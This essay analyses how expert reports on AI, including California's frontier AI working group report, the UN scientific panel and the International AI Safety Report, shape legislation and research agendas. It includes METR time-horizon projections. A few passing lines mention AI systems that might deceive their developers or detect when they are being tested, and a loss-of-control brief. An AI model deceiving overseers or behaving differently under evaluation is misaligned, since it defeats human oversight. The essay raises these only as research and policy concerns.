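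Bommasani and colleagues listed three "key instruments to increase transparency": whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information. Legislators copied the sentence into the law but left out third-party evaluations. They also cut the phrase "trust-but-verify approach" from a copied sentence on the benefits of transparency. Both cuts remove the idea that somebody outside the company should check what it publishes.

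Legislators also weakened the requirements to satisfy opponents. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. The higher threshold moved the bill further from the report. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) explains that the experts had cautioned against thresholds based on properties of the developer, because these could miss important companies, and thought that training compute might be the best option. Under the law, a developer with less revenue has only light duties, however capable its model is. At least one change strengthened the bill. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defined a catastrophe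 as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the final bill lowered the number of deaths to 50.

Much of what remained has other explanations. The whistleblower protections and the computing cluster were in SB 53 before the experts finished even their draft. The vetoed SB 1047 had also contained safety plans, incident reports and audits. Senator Scott Wiener's office connected SB 53 with the report but also said that the bill "codifies" companies' voluntary commitments. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues, so large developers were already doing part of what the law requires. New York's legislature passed a similar transparency bill in June 2025, a few days before California's experts published their final report.

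The copying may also have been partly symbolic. Governor Newsom had vetoed the senator's previous bill, SB 1047, so the senator had good reason to quote the governor's own experts. But symbolic use can still change the outcome. Newsom had objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, yet a year later he signed a bill whose coverage also depended on size and cost. The new bill was much milder, which probably mattered most, but the experts' support for computing thresholds must have made it easier for him to change position.

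The report therefore probably helped a bill become law and shaped its justification, while most of the law's policy tools came from elsewhere. Conditions were nearly ideal, because the governor had asked for the report, a senator had a bill ready, and both could meet the deadline. This isn't evidence that the report steered research. The law provides no research grants, and the computing cluster depends on a later appropriation. The law may help researchers indirectly by making companies publish their risk assessments, but companies' reports on risks from models they use internally go to the state in confidence.

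### Criticism of the UN panel

Critics of the UN panel have questioned its independence as well as its findings. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained that the panel had published a consensus that smoothed over disagreement, although its mandate was to document both agreement and disagreement. They did not claim that anyone had captured the panel, but they noted that it named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and published no declarations of its members' interests.

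These are fair complaints, though an academy report also hides disagreement among its authors. The lack of declarations matters more. Oweke reports in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology companies. Governments could not agree on detailed rules for the panel, so its leaders have to write its conflict-of-interest policy. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she was criticizing the execution of an idea she had supported.

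Tucker and colleagues also objected that the panel emphasized catastrophic risk over the existing harms of AI, without explaining how it chose its topics. This objection is only partly right, because the panel's summary discusses sexual deepfakes, harm to users' mental health and the erosion of trust before it turns to catastrophes, and two of its seven subject areas are about human rights and child safety. But the panel did not publish a method for ranking topics, so readers cannot tell whether the emphasis reflects the evidence or the interests of prominent members. The panel then chose loss of control as the subject of its first brief, which probably did not reassure the critics, although the Hugging Face incident was an obvious reason for the choice.

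In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) criticized the panel's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works toward "human-defined objectives" and is "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The UN panel instead described systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentioned neither designers nor objectives. Salvaggio argued that this makes AI look like an independent agent and draws attention away from the companies responsible for it.

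The OECD had removed "human-defined" and "designed" in 2023, so the panel was following an existing trend. Salvaggio also acknowledged that the panel, in one passage, blames harm mainly on decisions about design and deployment. Still, definitions are among the parts of a report that others are most likely to copy, as California's experts did with a definition of artificial general intelligence. If funders adopted the panel's wording, they might favor studies of how AI systems behave over studies of why companies build them that way.

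The panel has addressed some of its critics' concerns, though it does not seem to have answered them point by point. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), states that the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings and that the brief does not predict a severe loss of control. A day later, *Facts Over Fear* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a story from the news agency AFP, reported that the panel had warned against "apocalyptic" rhetoric. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN acknowledged "conflicts". These ties do not show that any finding is wrong, but they would have done less damage if the panel had disclosed them first.

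### Differences from earlier technologies

The UN panel argued that AI differs from earlier technologies because people have adopted it unusually fast, a few companies control the most powerful systems, and it affects mental rather than physical work. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users in two months. The companies' control is probably the most important of these differences for research agendas.

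In patient safety and biotechnology, committees could influence research through the agencies that paid for much of it. In AI, companies pay for a large share of the research, and only a handful of organizations have trained the most advanced models. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues, developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars in data center investment, many times NSF's annual budget. A university biologist in the 1970s could not easily ignore NIH, but a company that takes no federal grants would lose no funding by ignoring a federal research agenda.

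Public funders still have some influence, because university researchers can study fairly advanced systems without a company's permission. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues estimate that the best models with downloadable weights, which anyone can run and modify, are three to 12 months behind the leading closed ones. But university researchers cannot study how a company trains its next model or uses AI to supervise other AI, which the same group considers among the most urgent subjects. A committee that wanted research on those subjects would have to persuade the companies to allow it or recommend that a government require access.

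Companies can also act faster than governments. A research director convinced by a committee's argument could move staff to a new topic within weeks, without waiting for an appropriation. Company researchers help to write the Singapore lists, so the relevant people may already know the arguments. However, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the arguments had changed anything, because companies do not publish their grant records or internal budgets the way NSF and NIH publish their awards.

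Companies also produce much of the evidence. Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the UN panel warned about developers testing their own models, yet relied heavily on results from developers and organizations close to them. *To Err Is Human* extrapolated its estimated range of deaths from two studies of hospital records by university researchers, one in New York and one in Colorado and Utah. An AI committee that wanted equivalent evidence might first have to recommend a way to collect it.

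Experts also disagree more deeply about the size of the danger. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), some expected severe risks to be decades away, while others thought AI could endanger public safety within a few years. Both the report and the UN panel describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, they may adopt measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may be too late.

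Experts who disagree in this way can still agree on what to research. Someone who doubts that AI systems will deceive their developers and someone who fears it can both want a reliable test for deception. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues found that their contributors largely agreed on priorities, although people who attend a conference on AI safety probably agree with each other more than the field as a whole does.

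Agreement may also have been easy to reach because the list is long. The 2026 Singapore document usually gives four to six priorities for each policy area, such as cyberattacks, child safety and AI agents, and the summary attaches no budgets to them. A funder could support almost any safety project and find it on the list, as with the federal cybersecurity plan of 2006.

One part of the list is more useful because it identifies problems where a lack of research is not the main obstacle. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues consider the science of protecting children from AI-generated sexual images fairly mature, and think the main difficulty is getting companies to adopt common safeguards. They also think existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. The academies said much the same about computer security in 2002.

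In the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), Bliss and colleagues compare the present with the late 1990s, when companies connected their systems to networks faster than they learned to secure them. They expect AI to favor attackers in the near term and found no widely accepted way to measure how well AI systems attack or defend computers. "Incentives are key", Bliss said in Galvin (2026), *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*. If the comparison with the 1990s is right, the older cybersecurity reports are a better guide to AI than the UN panel's emphasis on novelty suggests. Those reports had some influence on research but much less on whether companies used the results.

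### The pace of AI and the length of a study

METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimated that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, 2026). A time horizon is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's tasks mostly involve software.

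A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) over *T* months. The academy studies that NSF staff rated highest took 22 months on average. Over that time there would be about six doublings:

2^(22/3.6) ≈ 70

The best public models can now complete some tasks that take a person 27 hours. If the trend held for another 22 months, they would complete tasks that take a person roughly 1,900 hours, close to a year of full-time work. The length of these tasks would grow about sixfold over the nine months that California's experts took, and about twofold over the UN panel's four months.

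The trend may not hold, and the projected growth depends heavily on the doubling time. In July 2026 the UN panel cited an estimate of four to seven months. At seven months, the time horizon would grow only about ninefold over a 22-month study. No forecast is needed for past growth. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and had risen as much as 27-fold by November 2026, although METR had changed to harder tasks in between. If a committee had started a 20-month study in March 2025, the systems available when it finished would have been very different from the ones it was asked about.

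The danger from AI would not grow in proportion to its time horizon. A 70-fold increase might matter a great deal for cyberattacks, which involve long sequences of computer work, but much less for the effects of chatbots on lonely teenagers.

A committee can also keep adding evidence until it sends its draft to reviewers, so its findings don't have to be 22 months old. Its questions are harder to update, because they are set by the charge that the sponsor agreed to at the start. A charge written in early 2025 might have been mainly about chatbots, with little about agents that work for a day without supervision.

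The academies' life sciences report shows how quickly a finding can become outdated. In March 2025, its committee concluded that available AI tools could design simple molecules such as toxins but not a new virus. That September, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced that they had used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria. They started from a known virus with a very small genome, and nobody had designed a virus that infects people, so the committee was not entirely wrong. But an official who read the report a year after its release could have been falsely reassured.

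Faster formats reduce this problem but leave less time for review and editing. Oweke notes that each round of assessments takes the international climate panel six to seven years and the biodiversity panel about three, which leaves time for extensive review. The UN's AI panel reports every year, and its thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. It released the brief on loss of control as an "advance unedited version" in time for a gathering of world leaders, and the press release prints nearly the same sentence twice in one quotation. The academies, by contrast, delayed a report by five days in November 2026 to correct authors' first names. Still, an official deciding what to do about AI agents in September 2026 would probably have preferred the unedited brief to a polished one published in 2028.

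Losing deliberation is more serious than a few typing errors. Weiss thought officials valued commission reports for settling differences, which a consultation by three authors cannot do. A panel that first met four months earlier may only have found wording vague enough for everyone to accept. Deliberation matters most on questions where experts disagree, such as how likely people are to lose control of AI, and less for a factual update on what current models can do.

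One compromise is to publish first and review afterward. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that working groups release preliminary reports every six months, and on urgent topics when necessary. They would then consult a wider committee before issuing final versions. Readers would get timely evidence and could later see what had changed, but journalists and officials might remember the draft and never read the corrected version.

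A faster report also does not make public money arrive faster. Congress took about a year to fund patient safety research after *To Err Is Human*, and researchers then needed time to apply, hire staff and publish. At the current rate, time horizons would increase about tenfold during a one-year wait for money alone. Speed is therefore most useful for advice to companies, safety institutes and other bodies that can act immediately. University grants may be better directed at broad subjects, such as how to test a system that can detect when it is being tested, than at particular models or techniques.

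### Assessment without recommendations

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel avoid recommendations so that governments with different policies can accept the same evidence. China and the United Kingdom, for example, could both nominate advisers to the International AI Safety Report without agreeing on how to regulate AI. If the report had recommended a licensing system, some governments would probably have withdrawn or argued over the wording, as they do when they approve the summaries of climate reports line by line.

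Expert panels find it hard to separate evidence from advice. The Stack, a technology news site, observed that the UN panel avoided policy recommendations but called for urgent and courageous regulation. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, published in Tech Policy Press, treated a UN-backed Global AI Fund as the panel's proposed response to the concentration of AI and argued that the fund would leave countries dependent on the same foreign companies. A panel that hints at policies attracts some of the controversy of a recommendation but gives no agency a specific request to act on.

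Neutrality also makes influence harder to achieve and to detect. The academy reports with the clearest effects made specific requests of named bodies, such as the research budget that *To Err Is Human* proposed. The International AI Safety Report identifies gaps in the evidence but does not make any official responsible for closing them.

California's experts avoided endorsing a bill, which would have drawn them into the fight over SB 1047, but they named measures that a legislator could put in one. Their advice was specific enough for legislators to copy and for outsiders to see what the legislators left out. This is only one case, in a state where the governor and the bill's author both wanted an agreement, and an international panel does not have a governor to advise.

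National committees could instead turn the international evidence into recommendations for their own governments. A committee that did not have to re-establish the basic facts could perhaps finish in six months and spend most of that time working out what to fund, how much it would cost and which agency should pay. The academies could do this for American research funders, but they would need a sponsor that can issue grant calls, unlike the family fund that paid for their 2026 consultation.
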